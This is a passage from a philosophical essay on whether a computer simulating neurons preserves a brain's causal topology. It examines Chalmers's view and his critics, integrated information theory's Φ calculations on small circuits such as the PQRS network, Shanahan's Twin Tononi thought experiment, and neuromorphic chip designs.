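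A's voltage therefore has a fixed address but no fixed place in the machine, and the hardware tracks which copy is the latest. This does not satisfy a strict reading of Chalmers's rule that each component must correspond to a distinct physical region. It does satisfy a looser rule that, at any moment, the latest copies of A's and B's voltages must be in different places and we must be able to change one without changing the other. The looser rule seems to be enough for an intervention.

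Where a simulation stores a neuron's values has little to do with the brain's wiring. Large simulations use many processors, each responsible for many neurons. *The NEST Dry-Run Mode* explains that NEST balances the work by assigning neurons, in numerical order, to each stream of work in turn. With four streams, neurons 1, 5 and 9 share one whether or not they are connected.

### The order of updates

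When several neurons share a processor, it has to update them in some order. In a circuit of two units that swap values at every tick, so that x′ = y and y′ = x, the state (1,0) should become (0,1). A badly written program might overwrite x with the value of y before copying x into y. Since x is already 0 when it is copied, the result is (0,0).

| Start | Both at once | x overwritten first |
|---|---|---|
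| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |

In the careless program, y gets its own old value back, so it no longer depends on x. If the program overwrote y first, x would keep its old value and no longer depend on y. Each line correctly copies one of the circuit's rules, but running the lines one after the other removes a dependence. Shortening the time step wouldn't help, because the circuit has no smaller steps.

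The same fault can be less obvious in a network of neurons. If spikes took effect immediately and the program always updated neuron A before neuron B, A's spikes would reach B in the same step, but B's would reach A one step later. Two connections that should have the same delay would then have different delays because of the order in which the program updates the neurons.

The remedy is to keep the old values until all the new ones are ready. The blogger Wyrd Smythe's *Failed States (part 1)* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A program for it can keep two copies of the grid, reading from one and writing to the other. A simulator like NEST doesn't need a second copy for its spikes, because every delay is at least one step, so a new spike can't change an input that another neuron reads in the same step.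 *Maintaining Causality in Discrete Time Neuronal Network Simulations* (Morrison and Diesmann, 2007) is a chapter on this problem.

Smythe doesn't think keeping two copies of the network's state is enough. Between one proper state of a simulated brain and the next, memory passes through up to 86 billion partly updated states, and Smythe asks what makes one of them the real one. With two copies, the program still has to specify which copy is the real state, and it does so only by a memory address.

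But the address makes a physical difference. Between updates, changing a number in the copy the processor is about to read affects the next state, while changing the other copy has no effect because the program is about to overwrite it. Chalmers's definition also requires only that each state reliably cause the right next state, so it allows states in between. Even a logic gate passes through intermediate voltages when it switches.

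The simulation matches the network only if we intervene between full updates of the network, when no unit is still waiting its turn. Suppose two units, B and Z, both copy A's value, and we change A after the processor has updated B but before it reaches Z. Z will respond to the change at this tick and B won't. In the modelled network, changing A would never affect only one of them.

### Shared code and circuits

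If we do intervene between updates, most of the changes we could make to the modelled network have a counterpart in the simulator:

| Change to the network | Change to the stored numbers | Same effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Set A's voltage once | Overwrite A's voltage | Yes |
| Hold A's voltage down | Overwrite it at every step | Yes |
| Cut the link from A to B | Set that connection's weight to 0 | Yes |
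| Stop one spike on its way | Remove the spike from the queue | Only if the queue keeps spikes separate |
| Make A alone leak faster | Change A's leak factor | Only if each neuron has its own |

The table of whole states that copied the two-unit circuit failed when we tried to cut a link, because each link was spread over several rows. In a simulator with a list of connections, each connection has its own weight, which we can change separately and which the program can also change when the network learns. C's voltage doesn't affect the calculation of B's unless C has a route to B. At this level the simulator appears to meet the weaker of Lorenz and Tull's two conditions, as long as its synapses don't share a random number generator.

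A network run by one processor can't meet the stricter condition, which forbids different variables from sharing hidden machinery. If all the neurons use one instruction for the leak and its factor is changed from 0.990 to 0.980, every neuron will leak about twice as fast. If the circuit that adds two numbers develops a fault and ignores the second number, every neuron will stop responding to its inputs. No single part of a brain has this role. An anaesthetic can affect billions of neurons at once, but it acts on each cell's own channels, and a dose applied to one cell can leave the others unaffected. All neurons depend on the heart, but their signals to one another don't pass through it.

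An error in the stored data can also create a connection. Suppose A's list of targets contains neuron 5, which is 0101 in binary. If one bit flips, this becomes 0111, and A's spikes will go to neuron 7 instead. An axon can't suddenly lead to a different cell, but the computer has a physical route from every neuron's numbers to every other neuron's, and only the stored list determines which routes the program uses.

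The program's instruction for the leak has no counterpart among the brain's parts. It represents the fact that charge escapes through every neuron's membrane at a certain rate. The instruction is a single physical record that someone can edit, while the leak in the brain is a regularity across many separate membranes.

### Objections about the hardware

Several critics conclude from facts like these that a computer loses the brain's causal topology. Harnad accepts that a computer running a simulation has a causal structure, but says it is the wrong one, because the hardware obeys the differential equations of circuits, not those of the system it models. He thinks the program mirrors the system only formally, in that people can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for parts of the system. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² describes the structure of a circle but is not itself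 round.

Comparing the program to symbols on a page leaves out what happens when the program runs. If we erase r on a page and write a larger number, x and y don't change, but raising A's stored voltage in the running program can change B's. A silicon chip could also follow a living cell's rule while obeying different equations from the cell, so a difference in equations doesn't settle whether the simulation preserves the causal topology. Harnad may be right that feeling depends on a system obeying particular equations, but then feeling would depend on more than causal topology.

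Smythe makes a more specific objection in *Causal Topology*. With 50 billion neurons and 64 bits for each, a simulation would need 3.2 trillion capacitors to store its state, and no capacitor directly affects another. Any causal topology must therefore come from the program and the processor. Smythe compares pulling a cord that rings a bell with handing someone a coded instruction to ring it. The bell rings either way, but through a completely different process. Yet Smythe expects that a "positronic brain", a science fiction term for an artificial brain with its own hardware, would work. Smythe could therefore accept the argument about replacing neurons with chips and disagree with Chalmers only when a program takes over.

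One thing can depend on another through an intermediary, so B's capacitors can depend on A's even though no wire runs between them. With either the cord or the note, whether the bell rings depends on what someone does at the other end. Causal topology leaves out how the connection works. A commenter on Smythe's post similarly argued that the physical causation in a running program may be scattered through a larger system but is still there. Smythe replied that it isn't like the causation in the thing the program simulates, which is correct at the level of capacitors and logic gates.

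Shawn Mikula, who has worked on mapping the wiring of brains, objects that a simulation on an ordinary computer lacks the brain's pattern of activity in space and time. Billions of neurons act in parallel in different parts of a brain, while the computer's logic gates operate in a very different pattern. Mikula allows that a computer with another design might have the right one. But such a pattern includes more than causal topology, which would stay the same if we stretched the network or moved its parts. If experience depends on where and when things happen, it isn't an organizational invariant and Chalmers is wrong about experience, but he could still be right that a simulation has the brain's causal topology.

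The objection that bears most directly on Chalmers's own definition comes from Beisbart's *Are We Sims?* (2014), a response to Nick Bostrom's argument that we may well be living in a computer simulation. Beisbart grants that the computer and the brain correspond in one way. If the computer prints the state of the whole network after every step, we can match each computer state that causes a printout with the network state on that printout, and the two sequences will run in the same order. Beisbart calls this analogy "extremely thin" because it matches only whole states and leaves out their parts.

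Beisbart then argues that if we vary one neuron's voltage slightly, the corresponding states of the computer won't differ only in one natural part of the machine, because the same printout can come from numbers stored in different places. He adds that fixing the places wouldn't solve the problem. In a simulation of gravity, for instance, each particle's motion depends on all the others, but the register that stores its position depends directly on only a few other registers and on the stored program, which corresponds to nothing among the particles. He concludes that a brain and a general-purpose computer simulating it do not implement the same CSA, at least if we have to divide both into natural parts.

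The argument about places seems to set too strict a standard for what counts as a natural part. The computer contains circuits that compare addresses and find the latest copy, and everything the program later does with A's voltage depends on them. So although "the latest value at A's address" may sound contrived, we don't have to invent this grouping after watching the machine run, as Putnam did with the rock.

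Beisbart's point about immediate causes is harder to answer, because the chain of operations between two steps of the simulation is unlike anything in the brain. But a description of a brain at the level of neurons also leaves out intermediate chains. A spike in one neuron changes the next by way of calcium channels, packets of transmitter, and receptors, and nobody thinks these stop the first neuron from affecting the second. The important difference is that these intermediate parts serve only one connection, while the processor serves all of them.

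Beisbart also presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks the simulating computer would be conscious. If its consciousness depends on being in one of the states that correspond to a conscious brain, it depends on a very artificial property. If only natural properties matter, a computer simulating a galaxy should be conscious too, since the hardware does the same sort of thing in both cases. But two programs on the same hardware can make the stored numbers depend on one another in different ways. Networks built from the same kind of neuron can also differ in this way, through their wiring alone, and we wouldn't call that difference artificial.

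### Merging the demons

Chalmers's defence of the shared processor comes in his reply to Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible answers. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers supposes that the rules simulate a brain neuron by neuron, with a slip of paper for each neuron, and connects the brain to the room by a series of small changes:

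1. Little demons replace the neurons one at a time, and each does the causal work of the neuron it replaces.
2. One demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons. This happens repeatedly until a single demon does everything.
3. That demon keeps track of all the neurons with marks on paper, or memorises them.

Chalmers calls the last demon only a "causal facilitator". It makes sure that the marks affect one another correctly, but the understanding and the experiences belong to the system as a whole. Even if the demon has memorised everything, Chalmers says, it doesn't share those experiences, just as it wouldn't share the experiences of an ant that crawled inside its skull. One physical system would then have two minds, as in his 2012 reply to Shagrir.

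We can test the mergers on the circuit that swaps x and y. Two demons each have a slip of paper, and at every tick each copies what was on the other's slip. If they start with 1 and 0, they have 0 and 1 after one tick. Now suppose one demon leaves and the other does both jobs. If it updates the first slip before the second, it overwrites the 1 before copying it, as the careless program did, and ends with 0 and 0. To avoid this, it has to remember the old value while it writes, which neither demon needed to do when they worked simultaneously. A merger can therefore destroy a dependence even if the remaining demon follows both of the old rules exactly.

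If the processor keeps the old value, all four transitions are correct, and we can still change either slip without changing the other. The circuit then meets Chalmers's conditions for a CSA, because he requires independent elements for the states but doesn't say that each needs its own processor.

It is less clear that the demon preserves the causal topology when it memorises everything. Suppose it remembers the pair of values as a single word: "north" for (0,0), "east" for (0,1), "south" for (1,0) and "west" for (1,1). At each tick, east becomes south, south becomes east, and the other words stay the same. The sequence of states is correct, but no separate part of the demon's memory stands for x. To change x from 0 to 1, we must replace north with south or east with west, depending on y. This is a finite-state automaton, which Chalmers considers too weak to describe a mind. The demon's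 memory would satisfy his definition only if it stored x and y so that one could change without the other.

The mergers always remove another kind of independence. Before any merger, a demon that fails and always writes 0 affects one neuron. After one merger it may affect two, and after the last it may affect all 86 billion. If the causal topology includes a separate mechanism for each neuron, it begins to change with the first merger.

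Chalmers could reply that the demons are part of how the connections work, a detail that causal topology leaves out. His list of harmless changes allows new links between parts, but it allows new parts only if they do the same local job as the old ones, and the last demon's job isn't local. On balance, his definition allows the mergers as long as the slips stay separate. But it does so because it requires so little of whatever changes the slips, and a critic can fairly say that this assumes the point in dispute.

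Chalmers says that the dancing qualia argument also applies to the mergers. It seems to apply equally well, because a person whose neurons depend on one demon would behave just like a person whose neurons depend on two. As long as any living neurons remained, though, the demon would have to keep up with them. With half of the brain merged and steps of 0.1 ms, that would mean updating 43 billion neurons 10,000 times a second. Someone who thinks that experience requires separate mechanisms can answer as Harnad did about silicon.

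### Godfrey-Smith on oscillations

The dispute about levels came up again when the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith commented on Chalmers's book *Reality+*. Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations in neurons, which involve ions moving across cell membranes. As Chalmers (2024) describes Godfrey-Smith's view in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, a computer could simulate these oscillations but would only represent their dynamics. Chalmers replies that parts of the computer affect other parts "in genuine patterns of oscillation", so the machine replicates the structure of the dynamics among the neurons, "at least at a certain level of abstraction".

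Suppose two neurons' voltages rise and fall together forty times a second. In the simulator, two stored numbers rise and fall as the processor rewrites them, and each new value depends on earlier ones. This is a real physical process, so Chalmers is right that something in the machine oscillates. But the two oscillations are synchronized only in the program's simulated time. In physical time, the processor may rewrite one number well before the other, so the two match only when we compare them at the end of a step, and forty cycles might take a minute.

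Godfrey-Smith asks how closely a perfect simulation would have to match the timing of two neurons that fire together. Chalmers again appeals to noise, which could easily make a neuron fire a femtosecond later. This answer covers small errors in the simulated times, but Chalmers needs the qualification about levels of abstraction to explain why events that happen together in a brain may happen one after another in the machine. He says the real disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness.

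In his published reply, *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith doesn't return to the question of whether parts of the computer affect one another. He says he discussed perfect simulation to challenge a different argument, that a perfect simulation of someone's brain would behave exactly like that person, so we should take seriously the idea that it is conscious. He puts the probability that simulations could have roughly humanlike experience at 10%. Chalmers considers biological views a serious possibility and expects that replacing real neurons may one day give us evidence. Such replacements could show whether people go on behaving normally, which Godfrey-Smith doubts, but Harnad's objection to relying on behaviour would still apply.

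### Whole steps and single operations

If we look only at whole update steps, a carefully written simulator has the same causal topology as the network it models. Each neuron's next state depends on its own present state and the spikes that reach it, each connection has a strength that we can change separately, and unconnected neurons don't affect one another. For a program like NEST, a whole step may have to mean a full cycle of updating neurons and delivering spikes.

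At the level of single machine operations, the simulation does not preserve the network's topology. A register's next value depends on the current instruction and a few other numbers, and the same register may hold a value for neuron A at one moment and for neuron B at the next. The simulated neurons have no mechanisms of their own, and they all depend on a program that corresponds to no part of the brain. Harnad, Smythe, Mikula and Beisbart are right about the machine at this level.

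Both descriptions can be true, since a system has a different causal topology at each grain. Under Chalmers's rule, the relevant grain is the whole step, because whole steps are fine enough to determine what the simulated brain will do. The critics can't reject that grain merely because a finer one looks different, since a brain also looks different at the level of molecules, where neurons are no longer the basic parts. They need a reason why the computer's smallest operations matter more than its whole steps. Integrated information theory is meant to supply one by choosing the grain from the causal powers of the physical units.

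## A small network and the computer that simulates it, compared by integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list five properties they think every experience must have: it exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure. They then work out what a physical system would need to have the same five properties, and hold that any system that meets these requirements is conscious.

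### Causal power and the measure Φ

IIT describes a system as a set of physical units, each of which can affect other things and be affected by them. A table records how the units affect one another by listing, for each state we could set them to, the probability of each possible next state. This table is much like that of a CSA with probabilistic rules, so IIT and Chalmers start from the same kind of information about a system.

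The two-unit circuit from earlier shows what IIT does with such a table. If the input u stays at 1, the rules become x′ = y and y′ = NOT x, and the state (1,0) leads to (0,0). Now suppose we cut the link from x to y and let a coin toss decide what y receives. The chance of reaching (0,0) falls from 1 to 1/2. IIT counts the loss in intrinsic bits, or ibits, which compare the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale and weight the result by how probable the transition is:

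1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 ibit

Cutting the link from y to x also removes 1 ibit. A full calculation also measures how much the present state constrains the previous one.

The integrated information of a system, written φ, is the smallest loss that any cut through it causes. If some cut causes no loss, φ is 0, and the system is a collection of smaller things rather than a whole. Every cut through this circuit causes some loss, so the circuit is a whole.

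Many overlapping groups of units in a brain could have some φ. Since an experience has definite borders, IIT adds the exclusion postulate, under which only the group with the most φ among those that overlap supports an experience. The postulate also applies to grain, which is the size of the units and the length of the time steps. One could treat a neuron as one unit or as thousands, and a step could last a microsecond or a tenth of a second, but only the grain with the most φ supports an experience.

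Within the winning group, each subset of units can have its own causes and effects, which can overlap with those of other subsets. These causes, effects and overlaps form the group's cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the structure's parts, including the overlaps, and is IIT's measure of how much consciousness there is. It can be large even for a tiny network, because four units have 15 subsets and there are more than 32,000 ways to pick two or more of those. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of six binary units. One is mostly feedforward and has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, while the other, a lattice full of loops, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

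None of this depends on what the units are made of. Chandaria and colleagues therefore classify IIT as a kind of functionalism about causal structure, since two systems with the same cause-effect structure would have the same experience. *What we are is more than what we do*, a 2021 essay by a supporter of the theory, accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's. Harnad, by contrast, suggests that feeling may depend on particular physical dynamics. Under IIT, as in Chalmers's view, a pattern of causes is enough, but according to IIT a computer running a simulation has the wrong pattern at the only grain that counts.

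### The same cycle of states with different wiring

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an example from Albantakis and colleagues of three systems with three binary units each. All three have the same global state-transition diagram, so they would be indistinguishable if each global state were given a single label. But their units interact differently, and they differ in Φ. One of the three isn't a single whole and splits into two smaller wholes with low Φ.

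Two units are enough to show how this can happen. The circuit above is a loop in which each unit depends on the other. A binary counter also has two units, but its rules are x′ = x XOR y and y′ = NOT y.

| Step | Loop | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| 3 | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| 4 | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The loop and the counter each cycle through four states, and we can match the cycles by pairing (1,1) in the loop with (1,0) in the counter, and (1,0) in the loop with (1,1) in the counter. In the counter, however, y affects x, but x never affects y. Replacing any input from x to y with a coin toss therefore changes nothing, so the counter's φ is 0.

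The example counts against the view that a mind depends only on the order of a system's whole states, but not against Chalmers, who rejected that view when he gave up finite-state automata for CSAs. Flipping x changes y at the next tick in the loop but not in the counter. A map that matches units with units therefore fails, and the two systems have different causal topologies by the test we have used throughout. So far, Chalmers's account agrees with IIT that the two systems differ.

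### A network of four units and a computer of 117

Research into which brain activity accompanies consciousness is of little help in deciding whether a computer is conscious, because it is tied to the human brain, as *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) points out. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* that only a theory grounded in experience can settle whether a computer that did everything we do would be conscious. They apply integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of systems in which a basic stored-program computer simulates a simpler system made of the same sort of on-off units.

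Chandaria and colleagues describe one of these pairs. The target network, PQRS, is named after its four binary units. It has loops, follows fixed rules, and produces a stream of binary outputs. The computer that simulates it has 117 units and is more feedforward. Given the same input, the two always produce the same output.

| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary units | 4 | 117 |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | Less than 6 ibits |

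Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience. They add that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brains, without replicating what we feel.

The experiment is more exact than most arguments about brains, but what it shows depends largely on what "equivalent" means. Findlay and colleagues claim "full functional equivalence". In a footnote, Chandaria and colleagues take this to mean that the computer and the network give the same outputs for the same inputs. They say that the computer's algorithm has a different structure from the network's, and that a computational functionalist therefore needn't treat the two as equivalent. If the computer matched the network only in its outputs, Chalmers could set the example aside without questioning IIT, because a table of input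 histories can match those outputs too.

A different algorithm doesn't settle the question by itself, though, because a stored-program computer can keep a separate record of P that we could change alone, with the right effects on Q, R and S. It is more useful to ask whether such a computer would still have a low Φ.

### How a clock breaks up the machine

A much smaller machine suggests that it would. Suppose we want to run the two-unit loop on a single set of shared gates. The machine has three memory cells, x, y and t, and a clock that takes it repeatedly through three phases:

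1. Copy x into t.
2. Copy y into x.
3. Write NOT t into y.

From (1,0), the machine reaches (0,0) after a full cycle, as the loop does in one tick. If we set y to 1 before the cycle starts, the machine ends at (1,0), which also matches the loop. Interventions on x and y between cycles always have the same effects as in the loop, so by the last section's standard this machine has the loop's causal topology at the grain of whole cycles.

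Measured over single ticks, the computer has a φ of 0 if we count the clock as part of the system. The clock determines which cells can change, but the cells don't affect the clock, so a cut that removes any influence of the cells on the clock makes no difference.

Suppose instead we leave the clock out. Albantakis and colleagues hold that, from a system's intrinsic perspective, units outside it are fixed background conditions. The clock then stays in its present phase, and only that phase's copying can take place. Each phase has just one link between cells, such as the link from y to x in phase 2. A single link can't form a loop, so φ is again 0 for any group of two or more cells. This leaves only single cells, each of which keeps its own value, and perhaps the clock, if its parts affect one another.

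IIT's defenders expect this kind of result for real computers. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in 2015 that a computer would probably break down into many small complexes (their word for the groups that exclusion picks out). *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) explains their reasoning, which is that a transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. That would be true of any number of transistors, which is some reason to think the small examples are a fair guide to large computers.

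It also explains the claim that the result doesn't depend on the function simulated. If phase 3 copied t into y without the NOT, the machine would simulate a different circuit, in which x and y swap values. The machine would still have one link in each phase and a clock that nothing affects. In a stored-program computer, simulating a different system changes the contents of memory but not the wiring. So according to IIT, no program could give an ordinary computer a rich experience, even if it simulated a highly integrated brain.

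### Whether whole cycles could count instead

The analysis so far covers only single ticks, but IIT requires us to examine every grain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chalmers asked on social media why some abstraction of an ordinary computer shouldn't be conscious, if applying IIT means searching all of a system's subsystems and abstractions for the ones with the greatest Φ. The paper answers that causal power depends on the physical connections, whatever might be running virtually at a higher level. This answer is too quick, because a higher-level description of a brain also leaves out most of the physical connections, and IIT allows such descriptions.

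Exclusion doesn't settle the question either. If we treat a full cycle of the three-phase machine as one step and look only at x and y, they have exactly the loop's table of probabilities and therefore its φ. Likewise, a computer that kept separate records of P, Q, R and S would have PQRS's table over whole cycles, and so its Φ of 391.25 ibits. Under exclusion, only the grain with the most φ counts, and that might well be the simulated network rather than the scattered fragments of hardware.

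IIT therefore needs a further rule about what can count as a unit at a coarser grain. Its defenders require that a group of parts be internally integrated before it counts as one larger unit, and that no part belong to two units. This rule excludes the simulation. In the three-phase machine, x affects y only through t and the clock. To treat x and y as units that affect each other directly, we'd have to assign the clock to one of them. But both depend on it equally, and it isn't integrated with either because nothing affects it.

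A brain may meet IIT's criteria even though the computer does not. The synapse between two neurons serves only that connection, so we can count it as part of the receiving cell. The parts of a cell also affect one another in both directions. IIT provides a principled basis for distinguishing such dedicated machinery from a shared processor, while Beisbart and the other critics of simulation do not.

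Nobody has confirmed that a brain passes. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a critical review of the theory, reports that researchers have never run the IIT calculation on a realistic model of any physical system. They have applied it to toy systems of binary units that change in discrete steps, assuming that the units have no smaller parts. A neuron has smaller and smaller parts, down to particles. The theory requires a search through every way of grouping these parts in space and time, and according to the review, no one has investigated how to do this.

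The review also mentions two mathematical obstacles. IIT weights all possible states equally before measuring how much a system narrows them down, but there is no way to give equal weight to every state of a continuous quantity, such as a voltage. The calculation also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, which is false at many grains. In the three-phase machine, for example, an observer who sees only x and y would find that y's value after phase 3 depends on x's value two ticks earlier, because t is hidden.

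These gaps weaken the comparison between PQRS and the computer more than they might appear to. PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 on the assumption that its four units are indivisible. If an engineer built PQRS from transistors, each unit would contain smaller ones, and the network would need to have more φ at the grain of the four units than at any other grain, a test the computer fails. The network would probably pass if each unit had its own well-integrated circuit, but the published figures don't test that conjecture. The claim that neurons (or groups of them) have the most φ in a real brain is also a conjecture.

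### Shanahan's simulated Tononi

Murray Shanahan, who works on artificial intelligence, accepts for the sake of argument that a digital simulation has almost no Φ and asks whether we could believe the consequences. He adapts the thought experiment in which chips replace neurons one at a time. A brain made of chips could keep all its physical loops and so its Φ, so in his version tiny robots digitise the signals that reach each neuron and send them to an outside computer, which works out the response. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them moves too, so by the end the loops exist only in the program.

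According to IIT, the patient's Φ falls as this goes on and is negligible by the last neuron, but his behaviour doesn't change. Shanahan imagines that the patient is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure, and calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan of his head, which shows that his biological neurons are inactive. He can refuse to believe the scan, conclude that he isn't conscious, or give up the view that a digital simulation feels nothing. Shanahan thinks he would have to give up that view, because Tononi and Koch wrote that their own consciousness was the one thing they were certain of, and the twin's brain works the same way as Tononi's.

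Shanahan then supposes that someone can switch the living neurons back on, with their connections updated to match those of the simulated neurons. The twin undergoes torture, and afterwards the biological Tononi returns with the memory of it. IIT implies that nobody felt any pain. Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before he wakes. If IIT is right, Tononi would get the money and nobody would suffer, but Shanahan thinks no supporter of the theory would accept the offer.

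They probably wouldn't accept the offer, but their refusal is weak evidence against them. Someone who was 95% sure of IIT would face a 5% chance of real torture for $10,000, and could sensibly decline. The offer tests how confident people are in the theory, and it would be just as unattractive if the theory were true.

Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is better. People who say they are certain that they are conscious haven't measured their own Φ. Shanahan imagines a machine that can calculate the Φ of anything, including itself. The machine has high Φ, so it correctly reports that it is conscious. A digital copy would run the same calculation on itself and correctly report that it isn't. Tononi and his twin, by contrast, say the same things for matching reasons, and the amount of Φ affects neither what they say nor their reasons for saying it. It is hard to see why only Tononi should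 be entitled to be certain that he is conscious.

An IIT theorist can answer that Tononi's statement has the right kind of cause. The brain activity that leads him to say "I am conscious" belongs to the cause-effect structure that is his experience, whereas the twin's words come from a process with no such structure. Similarly, two people may both say they see a tree when one of them is hallucinating. This answer is consistent, but it is awkward for IIT in particular because the theory rests on properties of experience that Albantakis and colleagues call immediate and irrefutable, and the twin would find them equally irrefutable while having no experience.

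Shanahan's argument needs two premises. The first is that the simulation keeps up with the living brain and matches its behaviour perfectly, which much of the evidence about neurons makes doubtful. The second is that claims to be conscious deserve equal trust when they have matching causes at the level of neurons. IIT conflicts with this second premise, much as it conflicts with the unfolding argument's requirement that a theory of consciousness be tested against what subjects report. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that IIT's small examples started that dispute over testing, which continues.

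Shanahan would keep IIT's mathematical measure but drop the claim to know in advance which machines are conscious. He doesn't conclude that functionalism is true.

### Kanai and Ma on units and grains

Kanai and Ma object to an earlier step. They agree with IIT that the structure relevant to consciousness must belong to the system itself, not to an observer's description. But some IIT arguments first classify the machine as a stored-program computer and then analyse its hardware elements. Kanai and Ma think this brings in an observer's point of view, because a unit needn't be a single physical element. It could combine several hardware variables, for example as a weighted sum, and they note that one could in principle apply IIT to such units.

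The complaint is a fair criticism of some of the arguments, but not of the theory's reason for starting with small units. Albantakis and colleagues recommend beginning with the smallest units that can make a difference, so that nothing is left out. A transistor qualifies because switching it changes other things, whatever engineers call it, and if it has smaller working parts, the analysis should begin with those. Weighted sums also bring back the problem that even a rock can be interpreted as running the network, if anyone may choose the sums freely.

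Kanai and Ma's conditions for a system's own states can limit this freedom. One condition is dynamical closure, which requires that the present state, the input and any intervention together determine the next state. In the three-phase machine, x and y meet this condition over whole cycles but not over single ticks, where the next state also depends on t and the phase of the clock. So closure favours the grain at which the simulation matches its target, and it does so independently of any observer. But it doesn't single out one grain, because x, y, t and the clock together are closed at every tick.

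Their other objection is to exclusion itself. They allow that a system may support experience at more than one grain. A simulation could then have the brain's experience at the grain of whole steps, even if something else were happening among its transistors. They claim only that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

The rule about larger units seems to matter more. If we grant IIT's claim that experience is cause-effect structure, the two premises combine as follows for a computer that keeps separate records of P, Q, R and S:

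| What may count as a larger unit | Only one grain counts | Several grains may count |
|---|---|---|
| Only groups that are integrated and share no parts | The simulation lacks PQRS's experience | It still lacks it |
| Any state with reliable effects over whole cycles | It has the experience if that grain has the most φ | It has the experience |

Giving up exclusion doesn't help the case for the simulation if the strict rule about units is kept. Under the looser rule, exclusion might even select the simulated network. So Kanai and Ma have to defend the looser rule to show that a simulation shares a brain's experience. IIT's defenders need an argument for the strict rule that doesn't just assume that shared machinery is disqualifying.

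Both positions have problems. If several grains count, a brain might have one experience at the level of neurons and others at the level of cell groups or whole regions, which resembles the multiplication of minds that Shagrir raised as an objection to Chalmers. Exclusion avoids this, but it makes experience depend on facts below the relevant grain. Suppose two people's neurons follow identical rules, but the inner workings of one person's neurons are so tightly integrated that the finer grain has more φ. Their brains would respond alike to every intervention on a neuron, and they would say the same things about what they felt, yet their experiences would differ. Experience would then not be an organizational invariant at the grain of neurons, and Chalmers would object with the dancing qualia argument.

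### The comparison without IIT's account of consciousness

A reader who thinks IIT is wrong about consciousness can still use Φ as a measure of wiring. Used this way, Findlay and colleagues' result confirms, as we had reason to expect, that the computer doesn't have PQRS's causal topology at the grain of single hardware units. Counting the units shows this without calculating Φ, since PQRS's four units can't correspond one to one with the computer's 117.

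The low Φ doesn't show that the pattern is missing over whole cycles. The three-phase machine has a φ of 0 for every group of its cells at single ticks and still passes the intervention test between cycles. A computer could have almost no Φ as hardware and still respond correctly to every change in its record of P.

The hardware's Φ also cannot be used to distinguish a faithful simulation from a bad one. If the result does not depend on the function simulated, a computer simulating Chandaria and colleagues' feedforward network (0.48 ibits) would have about as low a Φ as the same computer simulating the lattice (11,452 ibits), even though the stored numbers would depend on one another in very different ways. Mistakenly leaving out half of the lattice's connections would also change those dependencies, but would hardly change the hardware's Φ.

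The more useful part of the analysis is how it treats everything outside the chosen units. When we test a simulation for causal topology, we change the record of P, let the rest of the machine run, and see what happens to Q. IIT instead holds the rest of the machine fixed, so an effect that has to pass through a processor and a clock never reaches Q. There are therefore two kinds of dependence between simulated neurons, one that remains when we freeze the shared machinery and one that disappears. A simulation on a single processor has only the kind that disappears. Lorenz and Tull's stricter condition, which forbids variables from sharing hidden mechanisms, makes nearly the same distinction without reference to consciousness.

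## Neuromorphic chips

When one processor simulates a whole network, no simulated neuron has its own mechanism. Neuromorphic chips seem to solve this problem. Engineers design them to run networks of model neurons, with memory and computation close together and many small units working at once. If each neuron had its own unit, the hardware would match the network part for part, like the imagined brain made of silicon chips.

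Carver Mead introduced the word "neuromorphic" in 1990 for circuits that imitate the structure of the nervous system, but people now apply it to machines that have little in common. According to *Event-Based Vision at the Edge*, these machines differ mainly in whether a neuron is a circuit or software on a digital processor.

Three designs cover much of this range. SpiNNaker2 is a machine made of small general-purpose processors (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, *SpiNNaker2*, 2024). Loihi 2 has digital cores designed for neurons (Intel, *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*). BrainScaleS-2 is a chip with a separate analogue circuit for each neuron (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, 2022).

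| | SpiNNaker2 | Loihi 2 | BrainScaleS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | As many as fit in a core's memory, with 152 cores per chip | Up to 8,192 per core and about 1 million per chip | Up to 512 per chip |
| What neurons share | A core's processor, memory and program | A core's circuits and memory | A router for spikes and two processors for learning |
| How a spike travels | As a packet with the sender's number | As a message across a grid of links | As a digital packet with an address |
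| Time | Regular steps, fast enough for real time | Steps of varying length, under 200 nanoseconds at the shortest | Continuous, 1,000 times faster than a brain |

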